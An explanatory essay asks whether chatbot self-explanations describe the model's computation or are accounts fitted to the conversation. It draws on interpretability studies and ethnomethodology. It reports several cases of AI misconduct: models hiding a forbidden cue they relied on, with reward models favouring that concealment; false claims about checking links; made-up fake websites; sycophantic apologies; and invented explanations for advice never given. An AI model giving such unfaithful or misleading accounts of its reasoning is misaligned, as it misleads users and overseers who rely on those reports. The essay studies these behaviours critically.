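# Whether an AI system's stated reasons are accounts made for the conversation or reports of its computation

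## How a chatbot produces an answer to "why did you do that?"

A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. When people ask a chatbot why it suggested a diagnosis, why it wrote a line of code, or how it got a number, it usually gives a reason in fluent sentences. People rely on that reason when they check the answer or decide how far to trust it. Researchers call a model's statement, in words, of why it produced an output a self-explanation. They disagree about how self-explanations relate to the computation behind the output.

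In one small case, researchers have been able to compare a model's stated reasons with its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. To see how, they built a more readable stand-in for the model out of "features", parts that each respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 6, and traced which features had contributed to the answer. Two paths ran in parallel. In the path for rough size, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 fed a feature for a sum near 92. In the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table, fed a feature for a sum that ends in 5.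 Together the two paths gave 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but nothing like carrying appears in the trace. However, the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. The stated method also partly overlaps with the traced one, since both add the 6 and the 9. The researchers traced how the model produced 95, not how it produced its explanation, so the case shows that the two don't match but doesn't show where the explanation came from.

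The model's explanation that it carried the 1 is mostly wrong as a description of its computation, but it may be a good answer to the researchers' question. A person who asks "how did you get that?" about a sum often wants a way to see that the result is right, and carrying the 1 is a method anybody can follow on paper. Ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology, would call the explanation an account, which is a statement that makes conduct understandable or acceptable to the people it is for. An account may or may not also be an accurate report. To judge this one, it helps to know what information the model could use when it produced the explanation.

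### From the question to the reply

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model processes a conversation as one long document, with markers to show whose turn it is. When the user types "how did you get that?", the software adds the question to the end of the document and the model continues from there. The model has no separate routine for looking up a log of what it did before. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes the self-explanation as the product of a further forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) over a text that already contains the answer.

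That run still has more to work with than the words on the page. Nearly all current chatbots use an architecture called the transformer, whose workings Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay out in a survey of research on the insides of models. Every token position has an internal state, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds to it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

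The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position by itself. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from each position's state, and the match between the query at position t and the key at position s sets how much t takes from s:

w(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d)

Here q_t is the query, k_s is the key, and d is the number of entries in each. The sum in the denominator runs over every position r that t can draw on, which in a chatbot means t and every position before it. Position t then receives an average of the values, weighted by w.

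So while Claude was writing about carrying the 1, each new position could draw on the states at the position where it had produced the 95, including the features for "near 92" and "ends in 5". Since no position draws on what follows it, running the same model over the same transcript gives the earlier positions the same states again, apart from rounding. The software often caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. However, each layer can read only what earlier positions had computed up to the layer below, so later positions can use the results of the last few layers only in their own last layers, and can't use the final layer's output at all.

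A document reproduced in *Latent Introspection* (2026) counts C(m+n, n) of these routes between two points in the network that are m layers and n positions apart. It concludes that nobody can rule out introspection on architectural grounds. That seems right, but a path can exist without carrying relevant information, and Eftekharizadeh distinguishes information that is present in a model from information that the model causally uses. Those experiments did not settle whether explanations use the internal states that produced the decision.

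The model also has an easier source, the transcript, which contains the sum, the result and the question. Any competent writer could produce the sentence about carrying from these alone. For this reason, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the influence must not run through text the model has already written. The sentence about carrying fails because it is inaccurate. An accurate statement can still fail the other criteria. For example, a model that describes itself as a transformer because it learned to do so in training is correct without having inspected anything.

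### What may be missing by then

A model's earlier internal states can be recomputed only by running the same model over the same text, and often one or the other has changed. Many chatbots write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-5.6 models receive the reasoning from earlier turns by default, but older models do not. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Opus models from 4.5 onward and Sonnet models from 4.6 onward keep earlier reasoning in their context, while the company's software removes it for older versions. When a user asks one of those older models why it gave its last answer, the model works from the question and the answer without the reasoning that connected them.

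A conversation can also switch models partway through. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so a conversation that moves from Fable to Opus continues without that reasoning. If the user then asks about an earlier answer, Opus has to explain an answer that Fable computed. Any internal states Opus has for the earlier turns come from its own first pass over the transcript, including the text Fable wrote.

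Deleting a reasoning trace can also remove information from the model's stored states for the text that remains. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that writes its reasoning in blocks, summarises each block and then continues with the block hidden. The model computes the stored keys and values for each summary while the block is still visible. When the researchers discarded these and recomputed them from the summaries alone, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell by 15 percentage points, although the text of the summaries was unchanged. The problem set is small, but the mechanism is general. The stored states for an earlier answer can hold information about the reasoning that led to it, and that information is lost if the model reprocesses the answer without the reasoning.

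The reasoning text that Anthropic shows users is a summary written by a different model, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. A user who asks Claude about a phrase in the summary may therefore be asking about words Claude did not write. On several recent Claude models, a request to include the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused.

### How training shapes an explanation

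Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by simulating the explanations in its training text, written by people, who carry the 1. It had no such examples to copy for adding in a single step. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model had to learn to do sums "in its head" without hints, and it developed its own strategies. Training to predict human text rewards an explanation for resembling what a person would write, whether or not it matches the model's own method.

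Developers then train the model further on human preferences. People compare replies, or a second program, called a reward model, scores them instead. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) point out in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that a reward model receives only the prompt and the reply, so it cannot check a stated reason against the computation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. Accuracy was 18.1 points higher than when the book contained an unrelated solution, but the share of replies that acknowledged using the book differed by only 1.6 points. When a reward model chose the best of 16 replies to each problem, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgments fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

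Those last figures are easy to overinterpret. The advantage from having the solution in the book shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0 when the reward model selected replies, so it was not simply picking out more copying. In a companion task about gendered pronouns, though, selection raised the effect of the forbidden cue from 7.6 points to 20.9. Ferreira and colleagues built both tasks so that an instruction forbade using the thing that helped, and most conversations contain no such instruction. The experiment does establish an incentive not to mention the book, because among correct replies, those that acknowledged using it scored lower than those that didn't.

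### Three kinds of stated reason

The word "explanation" covers texts that stand in different relations to the answer, and evidence about one kind does not transfer automatically to another.

A model writes its reasoning trace before the answer and processes the trace as it writes the answer, so the trace can help produce it. How much it helps varies. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) describes experiments in which cutting the trace short lowered accuracy sharply on hard problems but hardly at all on easy ones. Writing the trace first also doesn't guarantee that it shaped the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple classifier can sometimes predict the final answer from the model's internal states before the trace begins.

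A chatbot may explain its answer in the same reply. One prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, asks for a short answer from a passage and then one to three sentences on why the answer follows. An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped produce it. But the instruction to explain was already in the prompt, so it may have affected the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking for an explanation changes how accurately a model answers.

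An explanation requested afterwards, like the one about carrying, comes in a later turn and responds to a question nobody had asked when the model answered. The gaps left by deleted reasoning and changes of model matter most for this kind of explanation. A model asked to explain an answer it has already given may also produce new reasoning instead, and Eftekharizadeh had to switch off the Qwen3 models' "thinking mode" to prevent this.

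### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge self-explanations by their faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, which depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms impress a layperson, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

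Claude's explanation of the sum, "I carried the 1", is plausible but, judging by the trace, unfaithful. If Claude had said that the total was somewhere near 92 and had to end in 5, its explanation would have been close to faithful, but most readers would have found it odd or suspected a mistake.

Models also give unfaithful explanations outside arithmetic. Eftekharizadeh placed a sentence before multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This made three small open models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked why they had chosen it, two of the models mentioned the expert in fewer than 2% of cases and the third in 6.4%. The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

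There are four competing views of a chatbot's stated reasons. The first is that a stated reason is an account prompted by the question and shaped by the conversation, and that further evidence is needed to determine whether it also describes the computation. The second is that it is an attempted report by a system that has no access to what it describes. The third is that self-explanations, despite their errors, carry information about the computation that produced the answer. The fourth is that giving a reason means making a commitment, so the way to test the reason is to check whether the model's later answers are consistent with it.

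## What ethnomethodology means by an account

The idea of an account in the first of these views comes from Harold Garfinkel (1917–2011), the American sociologist who founded ethnomethodology. He trained at Harvard in the 1940s under Talcott Parsons, who explained social order by shared norms and values. Garfinkel thought this explanation left out the work people do to make their conduct recognisable to each other when they queue, joke or give evidence in court. Whittle and Mueller, in *Ethnomethodology*, define the field as the study of the practical methods by which members of a group produce social organisation. The field's name refers to these methods, not to those of sociologists.

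Garfinkel was already using the word "ethnomethodology" in the 1950s. Schüttpelz, in *Vom Dokumentsinn zur Dokumentarischen Methode*, dates the vocabulary of accounts and accountability from 1963 onward. Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) made both the word and the vocabulary widely known.

### Accountability, indexicality and reflexivity

Garfinkel explained "accountable" as "observable-and-reportable". Conduct is accountable if people can see it, describe it and question it as conduct of a recognisable kind. A woman who stands behind the last person at a bus stop is visibly queuing, so nobody needs to ask what she is doing. If she walks to the front instead, someone may object, and she may answer that she only wants to read the timetable. Her answer is an account, which most accountable conduct never needs.

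Giving an account is itself an action, so others can question it in turn. Jayyusi (2025), in *Accounts*, describes accounts as practical actions and not "docile narratives". If the bus comes and the woman gets on first, she has to answer for her remark about the timetable too.

The meaning of an account depends on where and when someone gives it. Linguists call words such as "they" indexical, because a listener needs the context to know whom the speaker means. Garfinkel extended the idea to all talk and action. In Whittle and Mueller's example, a person who closes one eye may be getting rid of some grit, sharing a joke or flirting.

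Written explanations depend on context too. Rawls (2008), in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, describes research by Christian Heath and Paul Luff on British doctors who refused to use a computerised record system. The doctors' old notes were typically two or three lines long and gave the complaint, the diagnosis and the treatment in that order. When a serious complaint was followed by a trivial treatment, the next doctor could infer that the first had doubted the patient, although the first had not written this. The new records were more complete but lacked the arrangement that let doctors draw these inferences.

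An account is also part of the situation it describes. Garfinkel called this reflexivity, which in ethnomethodology does not mean self-reflection. Someone who answers yes to "was that a promise?" both describes an earlier remark and takes on the obligation. Whittle and Mueller also discuss traffic wardens, who have to tell abandoned cars from illegally parked ones although no single attribute separates them. Once a warden classes a car as abandoned, a truck can take it away, and everyone involved then treats it as abandoned. But accounts do not create everything they describe, since the warden's decision affects how people treat the car but not how long it had already stood there.

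### How jurors explained their verdicts

Garfinkel coined the term "ethnomethodology" while studying juries for a University of Chicago project, as Burns recounts in *Michael Lynch's law and science studies*. Garfinkel and a colleague, Saul Mendlovitz, used recordings of deliberations and interviews with jurors to study how people with no legal training do a juror's job. The jurors had to decide what had really happened and what only appeared to have happened, which witnesses to believe, and who was to blame. They cared about adequate evidence and adequate description, much as a scientist would, but they also wanted to be fair and to decide as the law required.

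The court's instructions changed the jurors' ordinary reasoning only a little. Garfinkel wrote that a person is 95 per cent juror before coming near a court. He reported that the jurors did not understand what made their decision correct until they had made it. They then went back over the deliberations, picked out what had led to the verdict and arranged this into a history that suited an official decision. When interviewers pointed out that the deliberations had gone differently from this history, jurors became anxious and wanted to hear that the verdict had been right anyway. Garfinkel suggested that everyday decision-making may have more to do with giving outcomes a legitimate history than with setting the conditions in advance for choosing one option over another.

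The study supports the claim that jurors worked out afterwards what had made the verdict *correct*, but not that they invented their reasons. The evidence may still have moved them at the time. A juror might side with an injured driver because one witness was convincing, and realise only later that the law approves of this ground. The later history would then be an account that also names a real cause. Garfinkel's chapter describes a pattern but does not count how many jurors showed it, so we can't tell from it how often the histories were accurate.

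### The counselling experiment

Nobody had an independent record of what had led the jurors to their decisions. In the counselling experiment, however, Garfinkel knew how the answers were produced, because he had arranged for them to be meaningless. He described the procedure in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)*, a conference paper that editors at the University of Siegen published in 2019.

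Ten undergraduates volunteered for what they believed was research on new ways of giving personal advice. Each student sat alone and described a serious problem over an intercom to a "counsellor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded comments. The counsellor was an experimenter reading a sequence of answers set in advance using a table of random numbers, half of them yes and half no. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same answers in the same order.

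One student, who was Jewish, had been dating a gentile girl for two months and sensed that his father disliked it. He asked whether he should go on seeing her, and the counsellor said no. The student reflected that an outsider might see things he could not. Later he asked whether he should still date her if his father gave permission but plainly did not mean it. This time the counsellor said yes. The student was surprised, and supposed that the counsellor did not know what his father was like. In his summary he said the counsellor had been "completely aware of the situation at hand", then qualified this, because the counsellor could not know how close he was to his father.

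Another student was failing physics. The counsellor told him that he could get a degree in physics, then that he could not develop good study habits. The student then asked whether the counsellor *still* believed in the degree if he thought the student's habits would not improve. The counsellor said no. Read alone, the two answers about the degree contradict each other, but the student's later question included a condition that the first lacked, so he could treat the new answer as a reasoned change of view. A few questions later, the counsellor told him that he should leave college and would get a commission in the Air Force. The student concluded that it was rather foolish to keep working for a degree, and remembered that inventing, the work he really wanted to do, did not require one.

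All ten students completed the exchange easily and could say what advice they had received. Garfinkel found that they heard each yes or no as a reply motivated by their question, and looked for what the counsellor "had in mind". If an answer did not fit, they might change what the question had meant, wait for later answers to make sense of it, or decide that the counsellor had learned something in the meantime. They also attributed thoughts from their own questions to the counsellor. The physics student asked whether he should come to college every evening after supper to study, heard "no", and reported that the counsellor had said he shouldn't. Some students suspected a trick, but their suspicions faded when the answers made good sense, especially if the advice matched what they already preferred. When students suspected deception, they took the answers as signs of a deceiver's plan. They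 found it hard to grasp that the answers had no connection with their questions.

Garfinkel used the experiment to demonstrate what he called the documentary method of interpretation. People treat what they see or hear as a sign of an underlying pattern, and use what they believe about the pattern to interpret the sign. He took the idea from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. Schüttpelz recalls Mannheim's example of a man who sees his friend give money to a beggar and later, from other things he knows about the friend, comes to see the gift as hypocrisy. The man treats the gift as evidence of his friend's character, and his beliefs about that character change what he takes the gift to have been. Mannheim's interpreter was a historian looking back on an age or an artist, but Garfinkel thought that everyone interprets this way all the time, within seconds and while the conversation is still going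 on.

Garfinkel's experiment had only ten subjects, and he printed just two of their transcripts and included no comparison group that talked to a real counsellor. It still shows that a listener can find coherent, considered advice in answers that no one had thought about. The students' sense of having been understood was therefore poor evidence that anyone had understood them. But they would presumably have interpreted a real counsellor's answers in the same way, and then they would often have been right. Garfinkel later studied conversations with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played the part of the counsellor.

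### Which reasons people accept

The students supplied reasons for someone else's answers, but people also have to give reasons for their own actions. In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), C. Wright Mills, another American sociologist, proposed studying motives as words that people use when someone questions an action. He argued that each kind of situation has its own stock of acceptable motives, and he considered a motive adequate if it satisfied the questioner. For example, a man who leaves his job may tell his colleagues that he wanted a new challenge and tell his wife that he wanted more money.

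Mills also thought that the words people use to explain an action could affect whether they do it. People ask themselves how they would explain an action, and sometimes they don't do it because they can find no good answer. A person who does find one may go ahead partly for that reason. The explanation they prepared for an audience would then exist before the action and help cause it.

Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman's *Accounts* (1968) brought the word "account" into general use in sociology. They used it more narrowly than Garfinkel did, for statements that people make when their behaviour is unexpected or open to blame. They divided these into excuses and justifications. In an excuse, a person admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility, for example by blaming an accident, a lack of information or somebody else. In a justification, the person accepts responsibility but denies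 that the act was bad, perhaps because it hurt nobody or because loyalty to a friend required it. An employee who comes in late might offer the excuse "my train was cancelled" or the justification "I stopped to help a cyclist who had been knocked down".

Scott and Lyman also asked when other people honour an account, meaning they accept it and let the matter drop. The account has to be weighty enough for the offence, and its grounds have to fit what everybody takes for granted about how things happen. A cancelled train excuses being forty minutes late, but not a week late. Because these conditions test whether an account is acceptable, a true account of an odd event can fail them and a well-chosen lie can pass.

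In *Explanations as Accounts* (1988), the conversation analyst John Heritage argued that in ordinary talk, people explain themselves mainly when they do not do what the previous speaker's turn called for. People usually give a reason for declining an invitation but not for accepting one, and they tend to mention something that prevents them from coming, not a lack of desire to come. In a recorded telephone call that Heritage discusses, a woman turns down a cup of coffee, explaining that she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone. This reason protects the friendship because it implies nothing about whether she likes the company. If she had given no reason, the other woman might well have wondered why she declined. A guest who accepts the coffee presumably has reasons as well, but nothing in the conversation calls for them, so the number of explanations people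 give doesn't show how many reasons they have.

Accounts also vary with the hearer. Harvey Sacks, who founded conversation analysis after working with Garfinkel, used the term recipient design for the ways speakers fit their talk to the person they are addressing. His standard example is how people refer to someone who is not there. A speaker says "Joe" to a listener who knows Joe and "a man I work with" to one who doesn't. Both expressions correctly identify the same man, and they differ only because the listeners do. So fitting a statement to its hearer does not have to make it less accurate, although it can, for instance when a speaker leaves out what the hearer would not like.

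### Plans and rules

People also describe their actions in advance, as plans. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued that a plan is a resource for action and not the mechanism that produces it. Her example was a canoeist above a set of rapids who plans to keep left, pass between the two big rocks, then work over to the right. The plan puts the canoeist in a good position to use the skills the descent depends on, but it doesn't contain the strokes, which the canoeist adjusts to the water from moment to moment.

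Xerox researchers had built a help system for a complicated photocopier, which matched users' actions against a plan for the job and displayed the next instruction. Suchman filmed pairs of people using it for the first time. The system could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. It could not detect their talk or puzzled searching, which would have shown a human helper that something was wrong. Users took each new display as a response to what they had just done, and could continue making mistakes for a long time before they or the machine detected the problem.

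Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon objected to Suchman's argument in *Situated Action* (1993). Simon was a founder of the symbolic approach to artificial intelligence, which explains thinking as the manipulation of internal symbols. They argued that nobody in that tradition believed a plan had to specify every movement. They said symbolic programs could take in new information, revise their plans and react quickly, so Suchman's observations required no new kind of theory. Suchman replied in the same journal that she had never denied that people make plans or that plans matter. She was asking how people use plans while acting, which one can't find out by assuming from the start that everything relevant happens as symbols in the head.

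The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both accepted that a plan leaves a great deal open, but they disagreed about what determines the rest. Neither Suchman nor Simon would say that a canoeist who recites her plan afterwards has described how she controlled the paddle. But the plan may well be why the canoe went down the left side of the river.

Official rules raise the same difficulty. Whittle and Mueller describe a study by Stewart Clegg of joiners on a building site, whose contracts said that they should not work in "inclement weather". Nobody had defined how bad the weather had to be, so the joiners invoked the rule and stopped work when they judged it bad enough. The rule made stopping legitimate, but someone who knew only the contract could not have predicted when they would stop. Rawls goes further and writes that, for Garfinkel, organisational constraint "does not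 order action" and that its function is retrospective, meaning that it matters when people have to answer for what they did. That seems too strong for the joiners, who could hardly have taken the same breaks on the same terms without that clause.

### Formal, situated and natural accounts

Accounts also differ in how much they depend on the occasion. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) distinguish formal, situated and natural accounts in *Holding AI to Account*, a study of what hospital staff would need from AI systems. Formal accounts, such as minutes, scripts and written explanations, are supposed to work much the same way wherever people use them. This makes them easy to reproduce but hard to adapt to a particular reader's difficulty.

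A situated account is given at a particular moment to a particular recipient. A person may give one because somebody asks, because they suspect that others have misunderstood, or as a commentary while they act. If the listener looks puzzled, the speaker can rephrase it. The speaker has to notice that someone needs an account, understand the local circumstances and know how to respond to them. Procter and colleagues list these demands as disadvantages for anyone designing an AI system.

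When conduct is naturally accountable, nobody has to explain it. Two radiologists with the same training, for example, may both see at once why one of them has marked a shadow on a scan. Procter and colleagues suggest that natural accountability might be the ideal for AI systems, and that formal accounts are the easiest to deliver. They add that a hospital clinician who acts on an AI system's explanation will have to answer for the decision, so the explanation becomes material for the clinician's own account.

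The boundaries between these types of account are not sharp. Procter and colleagues describe Garfinkel's study, with Egon Bittner, of patient files in a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s. Most of the files lacked information that seemed important, which made them poor statistical records, but they were adequate records of the clinic's dealings with a patient for readers who knew the staff, the procedures and the history. So even a formal document relied on what its readers could fill in. An account's type also doesn't determine its accuracy, since the minutes of a meeting can be less accurate than a remark in the corridor.

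### Indifference to whether an account is true

Ethnomethodologists usually describe how people produce and assess accounts without judging whether the accounts are correct, adequate or successful. Garfinkel and Sacks called this policy ethnomethodological indifference. Whittle and Mueller explain that in a study of a trial, the aim is to identify how the people in court arrive at what they take to be the facts, not to find out whether the prosecution or the defence is right or whether the jury reached the right verdict.

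Burns relates how Augustine Brannigan and Michael Lynch applied the policy to the trial of a Canadian man accused of lying under oath at his brother's drug trial. They examined how the prosecutor's cross-examination made him look like a liar, without asking whether he had lied. The defendant paused before he answered, returned questions with questions and gave conditional replies. An honest but nervous witness might do all of that, so the prosecutor had to present it as evasion. Brannigan and Lynch found that the way the man answered in court affected his credibility, as did what he said about the past. Their analysis would stand whether or not he had lied.

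The policy is easy to misstate, as the late employee shows. Suppose she arrives at twenty to ten for a nine o'clock start, her manager looks at the clock, and she says, "They cancelled the 8.12." Her statement has every property that the sociologists describe. The manager's look prompted it, and it suits its recipient, who takes the same line and so knows what "the 8.12" means. It is an excuse in Scott and Lyman's sense, and it repairs her standing as a punctual person. It is also true, and the cancellation may be the actual reason she was late.

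An analyst who sets aside whether her statement is true can describe all of this without looking at a timetable. But the analyst may not then write that the statement "is not a description of why she was late", because that is a claim about trains and her morning, which the analysis of the conversation does not support. The analyst also may not assume that the statement does describe the cause. Saying that nobody should presume an account to be a description leaves open whether it is one.

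Knowing that the train was cancelled doesn't settle whether she reported why she was late. She may have overslept and would have missed the 8.12 anyway, in which case what she said about the train is true but doesn't explain her lateness. Or she may blame the train every time she is late, and this morning the excuse happened to be right. Her words would then not be a report even today, because a report is a statement that would have been different if the events behind it had been different. To tell, one would have to know what she says when she is late and the trains are running. The manager has no reason to be indifferent to whether the excuse is true, and may look up the cancellation or ask a colleague who travels on the same line. Ethnomethodologists would want to study that too, including how managers decide that checking would be an insult.

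### Where the policy meets objections

Derek Edwards and Jonathan Potter went beyond setting the question aside. They founded discursive psychology, which studies what people accomplish when they talk about memories, beliefs and feelings. Their book *Discursive Psychology* (1992) re-examines the case of John Dean, a lawyer in Richard Nixon's White House who testified to the Senate about the Watergate cover-up in 1973. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had compared Dean's testimony with Nixon's secret tapes and found that Dean was often wrong about who had said what in a given meeting but right about what had been going on overall. Neisser treated this as evidence about how memory works. Edwards and Potter objected that Dean was also defending himself under hostile questioning, with a lot to lose, and that his claims to remember well or to be unsure of the exact words helped to make him credible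 and to limit his share of the blame.

On this approach, "I remember" is something a speaker does in a conversation, and the analyst should reject the assumption that it expresses a mental state behind the words. This goes further than indifference, which leaves that assumption untested. Edwards and Potter were right that Neisser could not treat the testimony as a neutral printout of Dean's memory, but that does not show that memory played no part in it. Dean did not have the tapes when he testified, yet he got the substance of the cover-up right. It is hard to see how he could have done so without retaining something from the meetings, whatever other purposes his words served in the hearing room.

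The other objection is that indifference leaves out what the person asking may most want to know. Wes Sharrock, an ethnomethodologist whom Whittle and Mueller quote, says that ethnomethodologists ask under what conditions people can recognise an action and identify "its cause (if any)", rather than under what conditions something would cause a person to act. This may be a reasonable division of labour for a sociologist of the workplace, but the late employee's manager has to decide whether to move the nine o'clock meeting, and for that she needs to know whether the problem is the railway or the alarm clock. Even an exact description of how the excuse worked will not tell her which it is. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that even the ordinary word "because" implies that the reason given was the cause, since a person can have a perfectly good reason for an act and yet have done it for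 another.

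## The view that chatbot explanations are accounts made for the conversation

The first of the four views treats a chatbot's explanation much like the late employee's remark about her train. The chatbot gives it because a question or complaint called for one, and it may or may not also describe what happened. The best evidence for this view comes from recorded conversations in which people confronted chatbots about mistakes. A reader can see what came just before each explanation and sometimes knows from other facts that it was false.

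### Complaints in the WildChat collection

In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Radboud University), Erdal (2025) studied how people hold chatbots responsible for errors. Erdal used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI collected them between April 2023 and April 2024 by offering free access to people who agreed to let it record their conversations.

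Erdal looked for conversations in which a user pointed out an error, received a reply and then objected again. Erdal found four by searching for words such as "wrong" and "actually" near the start of users' messages, and a fifth by chance. The chatbot tended to apologise in all five, so Erdal searched for conversations with apologies in consecutive replies and found 19 more. Erdal then analysed six of the 24 turn by turn. The 24 conversations show what kind of message came before a particular explanation, but not how often chatbots apologise, since most were selected because the chatbot apologised twice.

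In April 2023, a user who wanted better gaming performance from a laptop asked GPT-3.5 for the address of the manufacturer's driver page. The link didn't work. The user reported the error message and got an apology and another dead link, then asked for the Japanese site and got a third. The user wrote "wrong again", complained about having to find the page alone, and added, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." The chatbot apologised without offering a new link and, for the first time, gave a reason for the failure: "It seems like the link may have changed since I last checked."

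The chatbot had never checked a link. It had produced addresses that looked like the manufacturer's. An address in its training text may have gone out of date, so part of the sentence could be true by luck. The sentence still works well as an account. It is an excuse in Scott and Lyman's sense, because it admits that the link was bad and blames a change to somebody else's website. A helpful person who kept a list of links might say exactly this. We can't tell whether it satisfied the user, who moved on to other subjects without responding to it.

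In June 2023, another user wanted to get round the kind of restrictions that schools and employers place on iPads. The user first asked GPT-3.5 to play a character who would make up an answer when it didn't know one. The character gave several addresses for downloading the programming language Python, and none of them worked. After reporting this more than once, the user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The character replied "You got me there!", agreed that the sites were fake and apologised for misleading the user, who answered, "Dick move dude." In its last message, the chatbot dropped the character and said that it had not intended to mislead anyone.

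The user treated the dead links as failed attempts to help before the accusation and as deceit after the confession. Erdal concludes that the meaning of an error can emerge from the exchange, through an accusation and a reply that fits it. But the confession was partly true, since the model had made up the addresses, and the user's instructions, which were still in the text it was processing, called for made-up answers. Those instructions may not have been the cause, because the laptop user got made-up links without asking for any such character. The conversation gives no reason to believe that the chatbot planned to deceive, and the chatbot denied having such a plan one message later.

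Erdal calls this pattern performative accountability. When a user treats an error as something the chatbot should answer for, the chatbot produces a fitting reply, such as an apology, an admission or a reason. The idea extends Pütz and Esposito's argument in *Performance without understanding* (2024) that chatbots can help to clear up a misunderstanding without grasping what it is.

Pütz and Esposito told GPT-3.5 that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke". The chatbot replied as if the violin had broken. They kept these two turns fixed and varied the next one. When they only mentioned being left with small pieces of glass, the chatbot switched to advice about broken glass without admitting any mistake. When they wrote that they had not meant the violin, it apologised for misunderstanding. Its earlier reply was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the user's objection.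 The apologies also reused the user's wording, and one introduced a new error by saying that someone had dropped the bottle.

The same contrast appears in one of the WildChat conversations, about Nancy B., a Canadian patient who won the right to refuse treatment. GPT-3.5 described the case wrongly three times. It answered each correction with an apology and "You are correct", even when the next paragraph contradicted the correction. The user finally pasted in 175 words from a reliable source. Later the chatbot repeated an old mistake, that Nancy B.'s parents had opposed her decision. This time the user didn't call it a mistake and just asked for a version that left out the family. The chatbot wrote one with no apology or explanation.

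Erdal goes further than the first view requires and calls such explanations "inevitably misleading", arguing that a language model has no motives and no memory of why it produced an earlier reply. Transcripts can't establish that these explanations are always misleading. We know that "since I last checked" was false because we know from outside the conversation that the chatbot had no way to check, and we have no such fact for most explanations. A later turn can also draw on the model's internal states from earlier turns, so the lack of a separate memory doesn't tell us whether a particular explanation is right.

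The evidence is also old and limited. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and Erdal points out that current chatbots can usually search the web. One that says it checked a link may have done so. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 publications on AI by ethnomethodologists and conversation analysts, most of them about robots and voice assistants. By Erdal's count, only two dealt with chatbots, and neither chatbot ran on a large language model.

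### Explanations of advice that ChatGPT never gave

The laptop user complained about links that the chatbot had produced, but Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, asked ChatGPT to explain things it had not done. In a new chat with no history, she complained that ChatGPT had recommended planting radishes too late in the season. It apologised and said it had given generic timing based on the last frost, which suits tomatoes or beans better. It also took the blame for recommending a giraffe as chief executive of a start-up and for advising someone to trade a cow for three beans. It attributed the cow advice to "overly optimistic assumptions about the beans' potential".

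The giraffe and cow messages are weak evidence, because anyone would recognise them as jokes and might play along. The radishes are better evidence, because the complaint was ordinary and the explanation sounded like sensible gardening. Shane concludes that apologies and self-reflection from chatbots are meaningless, but the test supports only the narrower claim that describing an act can be enough to produce an explanation of it, whether or not the act took place. When the act did take place, it may still have influenced the explanation. A forgetful person who hears "you gave me bad advice yesterday" may make up a plausible reason, and on another day may remember the real one. Researchers have also run controlled experiments on choices that models never made.

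### What Garfinkel did with ELIZA

In Garfinkel's counselling experiment, students found reasons behind answers that had none. A few years later, Garfinkel looked for the same tendency in conversations with computers. Joseph Weizenbaum had built ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. The program searched a user's message for keywords and replied with phrases from a script. In the best-known script it played a psychotherapist, which allowed it to answer most statements with a question. Some users felt that it understood them, and Weizenbaum called this "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

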